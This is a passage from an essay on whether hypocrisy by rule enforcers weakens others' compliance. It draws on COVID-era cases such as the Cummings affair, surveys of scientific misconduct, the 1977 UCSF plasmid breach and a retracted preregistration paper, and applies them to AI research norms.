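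The verdicts could also reflect a comparison between two punishments. A juror who has just learned that Cash went free may find a life sentence for stealing a trolley even more unjust, but might still obey the law in everyday life.

*Moral spillovers* (Mullen and Nadler, 2008) tested for effects on real behaviour. Students read about the trial of a doctor accused of performing an illegal late abortion, and afterwards had to return a pen that the researchers had numbered in invisible ink. Among students with a strong moral conviction that abortion should be legal, 25 percent kept the pen if the jury had convicted the doctor and none did if it had acquitted him. The other students showed the reverse pattern, with 4 percent keeping the pen after a conviction and 15 percent after an acquittal. The reported statistics imply that the 25 percent was only three students out of twelve.

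Some students also read that the trial had been unfair. The prosecutor had defied a court order by attacking the doctor in the press, the jury was full of abortion opponents, and the judge had stopped the doctor from making a closing statement. Students noticed the unfairness, but it had no reliable effect on how willing they were to accept the verdict or on how many kept the pen. On Tyler's theory, it should have mattered a great deal.

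In a second study, 106 adults tossed a coin at home and reported the result, knowing that tails would earn them extra money and that nobody could check. Seventy-six percent of those who had first written about someone else's immoral act reported tails, compared with 63 percent of those who wrote about a frustrating task and 61 percent of those who described an ordinary Tuesday. Only the first figure was clearly above the 50 percent expected from honest reports, but the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

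In the experiments by Goerg and colleagues, people who saw someone lie broke similar rules themselves. This is better evidence that violations spread, but the liar was just another participant. None of this work involves an authority breaking its own rule, which happened in Britain in the spring of 2020.

### The Cummings affair

On 27 March 2020, four days into Britain's first lockdown, Dominic Cummings drove from London to Durham with his wife, who had suspected COVID-19, and their child. On 12 April the family made a 60-mile round trip to the town of Barnard Castle. Newspapers published the story on 22 May, and three days later Cummings defended his actions in a televised statement. He kept his job, although other officials who had broken the lockdown rules had apologised and resigned. The public therefore learned both that an adviser had ignored the rules and that the prime minister would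 excuse him. Excusing him looks more like a double standard than hypocrisy, and the studies of the affair can't separate the effects of the two.

Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020) were already running a survey at the time. For *The Cummings effect*, they analysed 220,755 questionnaires that 40,597 people in England, Scotland and Wales had filled in between 24 April and 11 June. Respondents rated their confidence in their government's handling of the pandemic from 1 to 7. People in England rated the central government, while people in Scotland and Wales rated their own devolved governments.

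In England, confidence in the Covid-19 response began to fall on 22 May and fell fastest around the televised statement. It dropped by 0.4 points between 21 and 25 May, according to City AM's *Dominic Cummings’ lockdown trip harmed confidence in Covid-19 response*, and hadn't recovered by mid-June.

Two comparisons make it likely that the affair caused the drop. Confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments didn't fall in the same way, which counts against causes that affected all of Britain, such as news about the virus. English confidence in the health service and in supplies of food and medicine also held steady, so people hadn't become gloomier in general. Confidence had fallen earlier, after the government announced on 10 May that it would start reopening England, but it had stabilised and even risen slightly before the affair. The evidence comes close to showing cause for one outcome,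 trust in the enforcer, although it isn't from a randomised experiment.

Fancourt and colleagues report much less about whether people kept to the rules. Adherence was already declining before the story broke. Over the next three weeks, the gap between England's decline and the declines in Scotland and Wales grew. Their argument that lost trust puts compliance at risk relies on earlier research linking trust with willingness to follow rules.

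The gap may have widened for other reasons. The nations no longer had the same rules, as England was reopening while Scotland and Wales kept their restrictions and told people so. *Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* points out that the official slogan had changed in May from "stay at home" to the vaguer "stay alert", that the government kept announcing new rules, and that people felt safer and knew less about the rules. Each of these could have made English people less careful even if Cummings had never left London.

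Smartphone records don't rely on people to tell the truth about their conduct. Calcea (2020), in *Has there been a “Cummings effect“ on lockdown compliance?*, found a sharp rise in driving and walking in Apple's data while the Cummings story was in the news, but warned that it was harder to prove that the story caused the rise. People in England had been allowed unlimited outdoor exercise since 13 May, so they could walk more in late May without breaking the rules.

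For comparison, suppose a conference discovers that Carla ran her secret experiment, and in the same month it shortens its consent form and changes its instructions to authors. If fewer papers then reported getting consent, the discovery would be only one of several possible causes.

### Cynics and angry people

In *Public compliance and COVID-19*, Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2020) asked a panel of just over 1,000 people in ten cities in England, Scotland and Wales about their views of Cummings and their own behaviour. The survey ran on 2–4 June, and 96 percent had heard the story. Of those, 84 percent considered his actions unjustified and 68 percent said they were angry.

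Eighty-four percent of participants agreed that people in power bend the rules when they need to, and 61 percent said the same of their own community. Only 16 percent agreed that it was all right to do so themselves. So at least 68 percent believed that the powerful bend the rules but did not agree that they could do it too. An enforcer's misconduct can evidently be widely known without most people treating it as permission.

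The minority who did take that view reported less social distancing and were less willing to cooperate with contact tracing, in which people who tested positive named their contacts, who then stayed at home. This cynicism predicted low compliance at least as strongly as any other factor in the study predicted high compliance, and it was strongly associated with the belief that people in power bend the rules. But people who were angry at Cummings reported more distancing and were less likely to think that they could bend the rules themselves.

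Jackson and colleagues describe these as two partly offsetting effects, and suggest that Cummings may have become a useful "anti-role model". Their data can't show that either effect occurred, because people's behaviour could have shaped their attitudes rather than the other way round. Someone who had been visiting friends throughout April had a motive to say that rules are flexible, and someone who had missed a parent's funeral to obey the rules had good reason to be furious with a person who broke them. The team had questioned the same panel in April and May, but this analysis used only the June answers, so it can't show who changed.

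All the measures of compliance were self-reports. In each of four situations, between 90 and 96 percent of people said they often or very often kept two metres away from others. A survey can't easily detect a large drop in compliance when nearly everyone claims to comply.

In the same panel, agreement that obeying the law benefits everyone, which the researchers took as a sign of legitimacy, predicted distancing in June but not compliance with the simpler lockdown of April and May. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people fall back on general attitudes to the law when specific rules become complicated. AI research norms are often vague. If they are right, an AI company's poor record would weaken compliance with a vague expectation, such as adequate testing, more than with a plain one, such as publishing a system card on release day.

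Whether people get angry or cynical may depend on whose side they think the offender is on. *Social norms, social identities and the COVID‐19 pandemic* argues that people who saw Cummings and the government as part of their own group would take his conduct as normal for people like them, while those who saw him as an outsider would take it as an example to avoid. The maze experiment by Bicchieri and colleagues found no such difference, but its groups mattered far less to people than political groups do.

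In interviews for *Understanding a constellation of eight COVID-19 disease prevention behaviours*, a 31-year-old who had seen politicians hugging at an international summit asked why she couldn't do the same with friends and family. A 65-year-old thought that after Cummings and Matt Hancock, a health secretary who broke distancing guidelines with an aide, "a lot of people, they gave up". He was describing other people, so his remark is evidence that some people expected compliance to collapse, not that it did. That expectation could itself matter to anyone who complies only when others do.

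### Leaders whose example changed behaviour

The clearest sign that a leader's conduct can change behaviour comes from Mexico, where President Andrés Manuel López Obrador kept holding public events while health officials were telling people to stay at home. An early version of the research, *Moral Force* (2022), found that in the days after his appearances, people moved around more in the states he had visited. A later paper by Daverio-Occhini and Montoya, also titled *Moral Force*, compared changes in movement between areas that supported him and areas that didn't. It used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts one area's change over time from another's. This design shows cause only if movement in the two kinds of area would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

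Movement increased in the areas that supported the president. Daverio-Occhini and Montoya estimate that this led to 38 percent more COVID-19 cases and 21 percent more deaths, and they attribute the increase in movement to his example rather than to general partisan differences. The outcome studied here is behaviour, and the evidence of causation is much stronger than in the studies of how the public behaved after the Cummings affair.

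But López Obrador disregarded the rule openly. His supporters may have thought he knew that the virus was less dangerous than officials claimed, and followed him because they trusted him. Cummings's critics did not trust him in this way. The Mexican evidence therefore concerns a respected leader's open disregard for a rule, and is of little use for judging what happens when the public discovers that an enforcer has been cheating. For AI, the closest parallel would be a famous laboratory that openly skips safety tests before releasing a model, and we would look for a similar effect among its admirers.

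*From Message to Messenger* (2023), a Belgian study, reports two field experiments from March and April 2021 in which people saw news and social media messages about politicians who followed or broke the health rules. Seeing politicians follow the rules seemed to make participants more inclined to do the same, apparently by raising their trust in the government, while seeing politicians break them reduced compliance. Unlike the British surveys, the study varied what people saw, so it supports a causal claim. However, it measured responses soon after people saw the messages, and an inclination to follow a rule can fade before people have a chance to act on it.

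*Prosocial Behavior in the Time of COVID-19* (Abel and Brown, 2022) describes an American experiment that found the opposite for politicians. In April 2020, about 690 people each watched a randomly assigned one-minute video, received a surprise bonus of 30 cents, and could donate any of it to an emergency health fund. People who saw private citizens ignoring social distancing gave less than those who saw citizens volunteering, as earlier research on bad examples would predict. But people who watched politicians fail in their duties gave 29 percent more than those who watched an inspiring speech by the governor of New York, and were 53 percent more likely to click on a link about volunteering.

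Most of the difference arose because the inspiring speech lowered giving compared with a neutral video about the science of the virus, not because the anti-role model raised it. Participants who saw the failing politicians were more likely to say that a personal responsibility to act had influenced their donation. Abel and Brown suggest that people treat a government's efforts as a substitute for their own and step in when it fails.

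The experiment measured real behaviour and showed a causal effect, but the stakes were a few cents, and giving to a charity isn't the same as obeying a rule. The politicians in it were accused of insider trading and playing down the virus, not of breaking restrictions they had imposed on others. The experiment's most useful lesson for AI is the contrast between peers and governments. If Dev sees Carla as a fellow researcher, her lapse may lead him to lapse too, as the citizens' lapses did. But if he sees her as part of a distant authority, he may decide that researchers need to look after forum users themselves.

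### The Downing Street parties

In late 2021, reporters revealed that Downing Street staff had held parties in 2020, when the government had banned most social gatherings. The hypocrisy was plainer than in the Cummings affair because the parties were attended by ministers who had written the rules and repeatedly urged people to follow them strictly. *Ethical leadership supports safety voice by increasing risk perception* recounts that police later fined dozens of people, including Prime Minister Boris Johnson and Chancellor Rishi Sunak.

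That December, in YouGov's *Few trust the Prime Minister to make the right decisions*, 46 percent of people said they were likely to follow a new rule against mixing with other households, and 46 percent said they were unlikely to. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre cited a survey in which one person in ten said they would ignore such a rule because some in government had done so.

These are stated intentions, and people are poor judges of their own reasons. Someone who is tired of restrictions can cite the parties as a more respectable excuse for seeing friends at Christmas. Many people had also been vaccinated by then and had less to fear from the virus than in 2020. England didn't reintroduce a ban on household mixing that winter, so nobody could check whether the people who said they would ignore one would have done so. No study appears to isolate the parties' effect on compliance.

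Still, if the one in ten meant what they said, the other 90 percent either would have complied or had some other reason not to. Ten percent is enough defectors to matter during an epidemic. A much smaller group might be too many for a norm against releasing dangerous models, because one release can undo everybody else's restraint.

### Advisers and their own habits

Scientific advisers have no power to fine anyone, which makes them more like the critics who enforce AI research norms. Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024), in *‘Follow the science’*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Britain and as many in the United States in February 2022. They found that trust in what scientists said about COVID-19 depended mainly on perceived competence, but also on scientists' behaviour. Their experiment varied traits such as competence and honesty, but not whether a scientist had kept the coronavirus rules. They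 had only survey answers on that, and people who already distrusted scientists may have assumed that they broke the rules.

Studies of climate researchers did vary the adviser's conduct. In the 2019 experiments by Attari, Krantz and Weber, a researcher's high energy use at home reduced his credibility much more than it reduced support for the policies he recommended. For most of the policies, credibility fell more than four times as much as support did, with each drop measured as a share of its scale's length.

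The same three researchers published an earlier study, in 2016, on personal conduct instead of policy. Participants read short accounts of a climate researcher who gave advice on saving energy and whose own flying or home energy use was high or low. Those who read about high use found him less credible and expressed weaker intentions to save energy themselves. Because both studies assigned the accounts at random, they show that an adviser's habits change how people answer, but neither measured how much energy participants actually used.

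The difference between the two outcomes makes sense because voters can support a carbon tax on its merits, and the tax would apply to the researcher too. Personal advice asks for a sacrifice that the adviser has visibly declined to make. If a critic from OpenAI says that governments should require system cards, listeners may overlook OpenAI's own late ones. They may be less forgiving if the critic asks a small competitor to delay a release voluntarily.

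Critics who advertise their own good conduct can put people off. In 2017 the psychologists Lauren Howe and Benoît Monin reported that overweight participants in their experiments were less drawn to doctors who emphasised their own fitness and healthy habits, because they expected such doctors to look down on them. The experiments measured interest in a doctor, not whether patients took the doctor's advice, but patients who avoid a doctor won't receive that advice.

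This seems to conflict with the solar panel campaign studied by Kraft-Todd and colleagues, where volunteers who had installed panels persuaded more neighbours than those who had not. One possible explanation is that a homeowner without solar panels has no reason to feel ashamed, while many overweight people have had years of unkind remarks. A critic who follows their own advice may therefore attract listeners who feel they just haven't acted yet, but repel those who feel they have already failed. A hobbyist who once released a harmful model might listen to Ana, who has confessed to her own bad experiment, and avoid a professor with a spotless record.

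### Answering criticism with a countercharge

In the climate studies, participants learned about the adviser's habits from a neutral description. In public disputes, the person being criticised is often the one who points out the critic's hypocrisy. Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin tested this situation in survey experiments published in 2024 on "whataboutism", the practice of answering an accusation by pointing to the accuser's own misdeeds. Americans read about their government criticising another country, and some also read that the other country had replied by citing something similar the United States had done.

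The countercharge lowered Americans' approval of their own government's criticism and their support for punishing the other country, for instance with sanctions. These effects were larger when the American misdeed was recent and resembled the one the US was criticizing. Who made the countercharge mattered little, so even a country that Americans disliked could use it effectively. Replies by the US government did little to reverse the effects.

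This fits how people judge hypocrites, who get no credit for admitting to a different fault from the one they condemn. It also suggests why an accused company might search its critic's history for a similar fault rather than a shocking one. If a rival complained about a missing system card, pointing out that the rival's own card was late last month would be a better reply than bringing up an old scandal over user data.

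The people who changed their minds in these experiments were the critic's own public. They weren't accused of anything or asked to comply with a norm. Chow and Levin measured their support for enforcement, and because the countercharge was assigned at random, the experiments can show that it reduced that support. In the model of Dev's decision, this would lower *a*, the share of the audience that heeds a condemnation, and perhaps *p* as well, if critics who lose their own side's backing stop criticising.

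A company's own engineers and customers could have the same role as the American public. Suppose they urge managers to stop doing business with a developer that released a dangerous model, and the developer responds by listing promises the company has broken. If the engineers become discouraged and the managers drop the matter, the developer escapes the sanction, even though it may have believed all along that the criticism was fair.

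## How scientists keep and break their own norms

People who heard about Cummings or the Downing Street parties were judging officials they had never met, whereas scientists mostly answer to one another. The colleagues who review a scientist's papers also write many of the rules, compete for the same grants and sometimes break the same rules. AI research norms work in much the same way but are fairly new, while sociologists have been asking scientists about scientific norms for decades.

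### Norms and counter-norms

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that he thought held science together. He argued that scientists feel bound by these norms because they consider them morally right as well as useful. In 1974 Ian Mitroff published interviews with 42 scientists who had studied moon rocks from the Apollo missions. He concluded that scientists also live by four opposite rules, which he called counter-norms.

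| Merton's norm | What it asks | Mitroff's counter-norm |
|---|---|---|
| Communism, now usually "communalism" | Treat findings as common property | Solitariness: keep findings to yourself |
| Universalism | Judge a claim without regard to who made it | Particularism: consider who made it |
| Disinterestedness | Work for the common enterprise | Interestedness: work for yourself or your group |
| Organised scepticism | Scrutinise every claim before accepting it | Organised dogmatism: defend your own theory and doubt other people's |

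Merton's norms allow personal credit. *Mertonian Norms and Counter-Norms*, a set of course notes, gives the example of Boyle's law, which is named after its discoverer but does not belong to him.

Mitroff saw the counter-norms as more than misconduct. A scientist may need a stubborn belief in an idea to keep working on it after the first three experiments fail, and keeping a result quiet until she has checked it may prevent a false alarm. Many of the moon scientists considered the ideal of the emotionally detached researcher naive.

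A scientist can sincerely endorse sharing and still hold data back. She wants to see the data behind other people's papers but gains by keeping her own when she has a grant application due. This makes data sharing something like a public goods game. *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists’ Work and Relationships* (Anderson, Ronning and colleagues, 2007) reports on focus groups with 51 early- and mid-career American scientists, who said that competition led to strategic game-playing and less open sharing.

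General norms also make it easy to find excuses. Two scientists who agree that people should share data may disagree about whether waiting a year counts as refusing, and each will probably have a good reason for her own delay. The sociologist Hillmert concludes from the literature on the social sciences that scholars have increasingly accepted Merton's principles as points of reference without fully following them.

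A scientist who believes in sharing data but keeps a dataset to herself is a hypocrite only if she condemns a rival for doing the same while she appears to share her own.

### What scientists think of one another

*Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007) compared the ideals scientists endorse with how they say they behave and how they think other scientists typically behave. It used answers from 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The gap was especially large between the ideals respondents endorsed and the behaviour they saw in others. On average, respondents thought other scientists' conduct fitted the counter-norms better than the norms.

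Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. They invited researchers in every field at 22 Dutch universities and university medical centres to take a survey, and 6,813 completed it. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents' own support for scientific norms averaged 6.1, but their rating of their peers' adherence averaged only 4.2. This doesn't prove that scientists judge others more harshly than themselves, because respondents were rating their own beliefs but their peers' conduct.

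Other surveys do ask scientists to compare their own conduct with other people's. According to Neuroscience News, a Swedish survey received more than 11,000 responses, in which 44 percent of researchers said they followed good research practice better than most, 55 percent said they were about as good, and 1 percent said they were worse. Gustav Tinghög, one of the study's researchers, called this a statistical impossibility. That is slightly too strong, since a few very poor researchers could lower the average, but the 44-to-1 ratio of "better" to "worse" does suggest that some respondents flattered themselves.

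Scientists also report far more misconduct by colleagues than by themselves. According to *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, three meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier surveys) found that 2 to 3 percent of researchers admitted to inventing or falsifying data or plagiarising, whereas 14 to 30 percent had seen colleagues do so. Between 10 and 13 percent admitted to lesser faults, known as questionable research practices, and 29 to 40 percent had observed them.

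People may be hiding their own misconduct, but the figures could differ even if everyone answered honestly. Among 100 scientists in ten groups of ten, for example, three groups might each have one fabricator. If everyone in those groups knows about it, three people will admit to fabricating data and 27 will say they have seen a colleague do it.

If Dev, the doctoral student, resembles the Dutch respondents, he already thinks his peers keep their norms only moderately well. He would then learn little new about his field from Carla's secret experiment, so *n*, the share of peers he thinks comply in the model, would hardly fall. But the lower *n* is, the closer he is to the point where he stops complying, so even a small drop could matter.

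Telling researchers how their peers really behave could raise *n*, depending on the behaviour. Fewer than 1 percent of the Dutch respondents said they often reviewed colleagues' work unfairly, but 17.5 percent said they often left valid negative results unpublished, and 51.3 percent said they often did at least one of the survey's 11 questionable practices. A university that announced that last figure would repeat the mistake of the Petrified Forest sign about past thefts.

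### Unfair treatment and fear of reviewers

Brian Martinson and colleagues reported in 2006 that American scientists who felt unfairly treated were more likely to admit to misbehaviour. They measured whether scientists thought their rewards matched their efforts and whether they thought procedures were fair. *The importance of organizational justice in ensuring research integrity* reports a later survey, sent in 2006 and 2007 to 5,000 randomly selected biomedical and social scientists at 50 leading American research universities. Again, those who considered their workplace fair reported less misbehaviour. Tyler's theory of legitimacy would predict this, but scientists who have misbehaved also have a motive to describe the system as unfair.

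The Dutch survey measured fairness and rough counterparts of three terms in the model of Dev's decision: belief in the norms (*m*), peers' adherence to them (*n*) and the chance that reviewers would notice a questionable practice (*p*). For each scale, Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated the factor by which the odds of misbehaving changed when a researcher scored one standard deviation higher, with the other scales held constant. A factor below 1 means lower odds of misbehaving.

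| One standard deviation more of | Odds of often using a questionable practice | Odds of having fabricated or falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in scientific norms | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Peers' perceived adherence | 0.91 | 1.20 (could be chance) |
| Perceived fairness | 0.91 | 0.96 (could be chance) |
| Expected detection by reviewers | 0.99 (could be chance) | 0.62 |
| Pressure to publish | 1.22 | 1.09 (could be chance) |

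These associations are mostly small. On average, researchers have a 51 percent chance of often using a questionable practice. That chance is about 48 percent for those whose belief in the norms is one standard deviation stronger than average, and about 56 percent for those who feel one standard deviation more pressure to publish. So pressure, which makes complying harder, seems to matter somewhat more than either belief or peers.

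Researchers who expected reviewers to catch misconduct were less likely to have invented or falsified data. The odds ratio was 0.62, which would lower the average rate of 8.3 percent to about 5.3 percent. But expecting detection made no difference to smaller lapses. Perhaps reviewers who notice a missing limitation usually just ask the author to add a paragraph, whereas reviewers who notice invented data can end the author's career. If so, discrediting a reviewer would do little to increase smaller lapses, because fear of reviewers wasn't preventing them.

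The causation could also run the other way. Someone who has gotten fabricated data past three reviewers has good reason to think that reviewers don't notice much. Each respondent answered the survey only once, so the results can't distinguish this from deterrence.

None of the Dutch scales measured whether the people who enforce the rules follow them. The closest ones concerned mentors. Researchers whose mentors had taught them how to survive in their field reported more questionable practices, by 0.04 points on a seven-point scale, and those whose mentors had taught them responsible conduct reported fewer, by 0.02 points. These differences are too small to show that mentors' example has a strong influence.

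### How honest the answers are

Estimates of serious misconduct vary widely. In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021), 0.2 to 0.3 percent of respondents admitted to it. The Dutch estimate for fabrication or falsification alone was about 30 times higher.

The Dutch researchers may really be worse, but they also had more protection. For the two questions about misconduct, Gopalakrishna and colleagues used a method called randomised response, in which chance decides whether some people's answers mean anything. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each respondent privately rolls a die. Those who roll a one must answer yes, those who roll a six must answer no, and the rest tell the truth. If *x* is the true share of offenders, the share who answer yes is

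1/6 + (2/3) × *x*.

If 22 percent answer yes, *x* is 8 percent, but nobody can tell which of them said yes only because of the die roll. The method makes it safer to confess, but the added noise makes the estimate less precise. The Dutch estimate is 8.3 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6.2 to 10.3 percent.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* asked about 25 questionable practices and found that between 10 and 64 percent of researchers in Denmark had used each one. A parallel survey in other countries found almost the same range. Estimates that accounted for how often researchers used the practices were about a third as high, which suggests that many scientists break these norms occasionally and fewer do so habitually.

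All these surveys also miss the people who don't reply. About 21 percent responded at the Dutch institutions where a response rate could be calculated, and about 23 percent of the Norwegians who received a questionnaire returned it (7,291 of 31,206). Researchers who had broken norms may have avoided the surveys, but others may simply have been too busy to reply, so it is unclear which way nonresponse biases the results.

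Surveys can describe how often scientists break their norms, but not how they react when someone who helped set a norm turns out to have broken it. Two well-documented episodes come closer to showing that reaction.

### The uncertified plasmid

Around 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to splice DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a summer course in 1971, and an instructor, Robert Pollack, was worried and phoned Berg to argue against it. Berg dropped the experiment. According to the US genome institute NHGRI, in 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers to stop most experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until they knew more about the risks. One of the ten was Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

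Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a US bioethics commission in 1997, found no known violation of the moratorium. In 1976 the NIH replaced the voluntary arrangement with guidelines for the research it funded. These let scientists put mammalian genes into bacteria only by using plasmids (small rings of DNA that carry genes into cells) that the NIH had certified.

Boyer's laboratory had built a new plasmid, pBR322, that was easier to use than the older ones. In January 1977 an NIH committee approved it provisionally, but the NIH director still had to certify it. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently didn't know that approval and certification were different. He used pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene, with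 the agreement of William Rutter, the head of his department. Peter Seeburg, also at UCSF, used it to clone the growth hormone gene.

The researchers had broken the rule by accident but continued after they found out. Members of Goodman's laboratory learned on 4 February that the NIH hadn't certified the plasmid, and the university accepts that the experiments went on until at least 3 March. That month Rutter phoned the NIH's deputy director, in a call he later said he had designed "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In May Rutter and Goodman announced at a press conference that they had cloned the insulin gene, and didn't mention the breach.

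The journal *Science* exposed the forbidden experiments on 30 September, and a Senate hearing followed. Investigations by UCSF and the NIH ended with "no further action". But in 1995, a federal judge hearing a patent dispute between the university and the drug company Eli Lilly found that the researchers had kept DNA from the experiments and published data from it as if they had used a certified plasmid. The judge also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate, and ruled two patents unenforceable.

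An appeals court reversed that ruling. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, explained that naming the wrong plasmid would not have changed a patent examiner's decision. The reversal did not clear the researchers of misreporting, since Lourie also wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used".

The people involved had different roles, so this isn't a simple case of scientists calling for restraint and then cheating. Boyer signed the letter and his laboratory made the plasmid, but other people did the forbidden experiments. Goodman and Rutter supervised the insulin work but hadn't signed the letter. Goodman's notes of a March call to Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded, read "Problem that in Boyer plasmid. Lay low. Not approved." The notes show that Goodman knew about the problem, but they don't show that Boyer did. A member of the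 public in 1977 might still have called the whole group hypocrites, because they all belonged to a profession that was telling Congress it could regulate itself.

### What happened to the rule-breakers, and to the rules

The lack of punishment at UCSF is more striking when compared with the case of Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist who had helped develop the NIH guidelines but openly called the dangers imaginary. Soon after the UCSF story broke, an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. The NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months during an inquiry, which found that he had followed the safety rules all along but had misled Harvard's safety committee about why his grants were delayed. Someone comparing the two cases could have concluded that mocking the rules was riskier than quietly breaking them.

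Martin Cline fared much worse. In 1980 Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, after telling both that he wouldn't use it. He didn't have his university's approval. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to applications for similar work. Cook-Deegan thinks the main penalty was the damage to Cline's reputation, which was fitting if he had acted to enhance it. Cline's offence was also much graver than UCSF's, because it was deliberate from the start and exposed sick people to radiation.

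Cook-Deegan judges that other scientists mostly respected the guidelines, including many in private industry who had no obligation to, and he knows of only two violations, the one at UCSF and Cline's. But his history doesn't count how many laboratories followed the rules before and after the UCSF violation was exposed in September 1977, so it can't show whether compliance fell. The UCSF violation stayed out of the press for about half a year, and Cline's came to light through rumours, so other violations may never have been discovered.

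Even if compliance held up, that wouldn't show the scandal was harmless. The NIH had certified pBR322 on 7 July, almost three months before the story broke, so nobody who read it had any reason to copy that breach. Scientists were also afraid of Congress, where members introduced 16 bills over a few years to regulate the research, and they had reason to think another breach would bring harsher rules for everyone. Evidence was also accumulating that the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared, which let the NIH adapt its guidelines. Cook-Deegan suspects that heavier or less flexible rules would have led to more violations. In the model, the cost of complying, *c*, was falling while the critics' credibility may have been falling too, so even good records of compliance would be hard to interpret.

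Cook-Deegan also suggests that if the story had broken in the spring of 1977, when Congress was debating the bills, it might have destroyed confidence in the NIH's system, or strengthened it by showing that scientists dealt openly with even a minor, accidental breach. He thinks the outcome would have depended at least as much on how UCSF handled the breach as on the breach itself.

### A retracted paper about rigour

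The second episode, over preregistration, comes closer to hypocrisy than the plasmid affair, in which nobody clearly condemned a fault and also committed it. Preregistration means recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results, which makes it harder to search the data for something interesting and then present it as a prediction. Psychologists campaigned for it in the 2010s, after many well-known findings had failed to hold up when other teams repeated the experiments.

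In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by 17 researchers, some of them leaders of that campaign. They included Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, and a member of Data Colada, a blog that has exposed other scientists' questionable practices. The paper seemed to vindicate them. According to *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, a news report, it claimed that preregistration, large samples and openness about methods had raised the replicability of 16 findings to 86 percent, compared with 30 to 70 percent in some earlier analyses. The Center for Open Science's *the reforms are working* presented it as an answer to people who thought low replicability was inherent in studying something as complex as human behaviour.

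The paper also stated that its own analyses were preregistered. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer couldn't find a preregistration for the main ones. The blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), published later that month, reports that the authors still couldn't say whether one existed a week after Bak-Coleman and others had asked them. The post suggests that the reputation of researchers like Nosek may have made reviewers feel less need to check. If so, the authors' standing as norm enforcers protected them from the scrutiny they had recommended for others.

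The journal investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. The notice (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, *Retraction Note*) cited "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim". It also said that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, which preregistration is meant to prevent. Whether this was hypocrisy depends partly on what the researchers knew. With 17 people on a project that lasted years, some may have assumed that someone else had handled the preregistration.

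The retraction was the main penalty, and one of the critics says the editors left the authors free to submit a new paper based on the study's original purpose. Some people thought even the retraction was strict. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, describes reviewing the paper for the journal's investigation. A commenter on her post objected that missing preregistrations and overblown causal claims are so common that a journal would have to retract enormous numbers of papers if it retracted every one with these problems. Jessica, a computer scientist with no ties to the reform movement, agreed that this paper had received far more scrutiny than the average sloppy one. But she didn't think singling it out was unjust, partly because peer reviewers had warned the authors about some of the problems years earlier.

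Singling out reformers is a kind of double standard that holds enforcers to stricter rules than other scientists. It fits the finding by Alicke and colleagues that people were hard on a priest who broke the rule he preached. It may also do harm if scientists learn from it that campaigning for rigour invites closer inspection than keeping quiet.

### Whether preregistration suffered

Before the affair, Jessica had assumed that open-science advocates were doing some good. Afterwards she doubted whether much of the research on fixing science was serious, but she still told readers to preregister if they found it helpful and to make their materials open "because you should". She continued to endorse at least one of the enforcers' norms after losing trust in them and their evidence. This is one person's account, and she doesn't say whether anyone preregistered less.

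The affair could affect compliance in either direction. A psychologist who never liked preregistration now has a good retort to colleagues who demand it. But the affair also showed that someone might look for the preregistration a paper claims to have, and that a journal might retract the paper if there isn't one. In the model, *a* may have fallen while *p* rose. Bak-Coleman and Devezer could check the claim because the project's files were public, and files from an AI company's safety tests seldom are.

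Researchers could look for an effect more easily here than in the plasmid affair, because online registries record the date of each preregistration. They could count the plans that psychologists filed each month before and after September 2024, and compare the trend with that in a field where few people had heard of the retraction. They would also have to allow for changes in journals' requirements over the same period. The count wouldn't detect the fault that led to the retraction, since a researcher can file a plan and then report something else. To measure compliance properly, they would have to compare a sample of published papers with their plans.

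Another option would be to repeat an earlier survey. The Dutch team's companion study, *Prevalence of responsible research practices among academics in The Netherlands*, set out to measure preregistration, among other practices, in a 2020 survey, well before the paper appeared. The team could ask the same questions again, add one about whether respondents had heard about the retraction, and compare those who had with those who hadn't. But the people who follow such news are probably the ones who care most about preregistration, so a simple comparison could make the scandal look harmless when it wasn't.

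## Condemnations of hobbyists and academics: GPT-4chan and later cases

In June 2022 several hundred AI researchers condemned Yannic Kilcher, who had trained a language model on abusive posts and used it to post on a message board. Unlike the psychologists behind the retracted paper on rigour, who had campaigned for the rule they broke and whom a journal could punish, Kilcher had never campaigned for his critics' rules, and no journal or university could punish him. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* describes him as chief technology officer of a company called DeepJudge, so he was no amateur. But he built GPT-4chan for his YouTube channel, with no ethics panel to satisfy, so his critics had about as little power over him as over a hobbyist.

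### The bots and the letter

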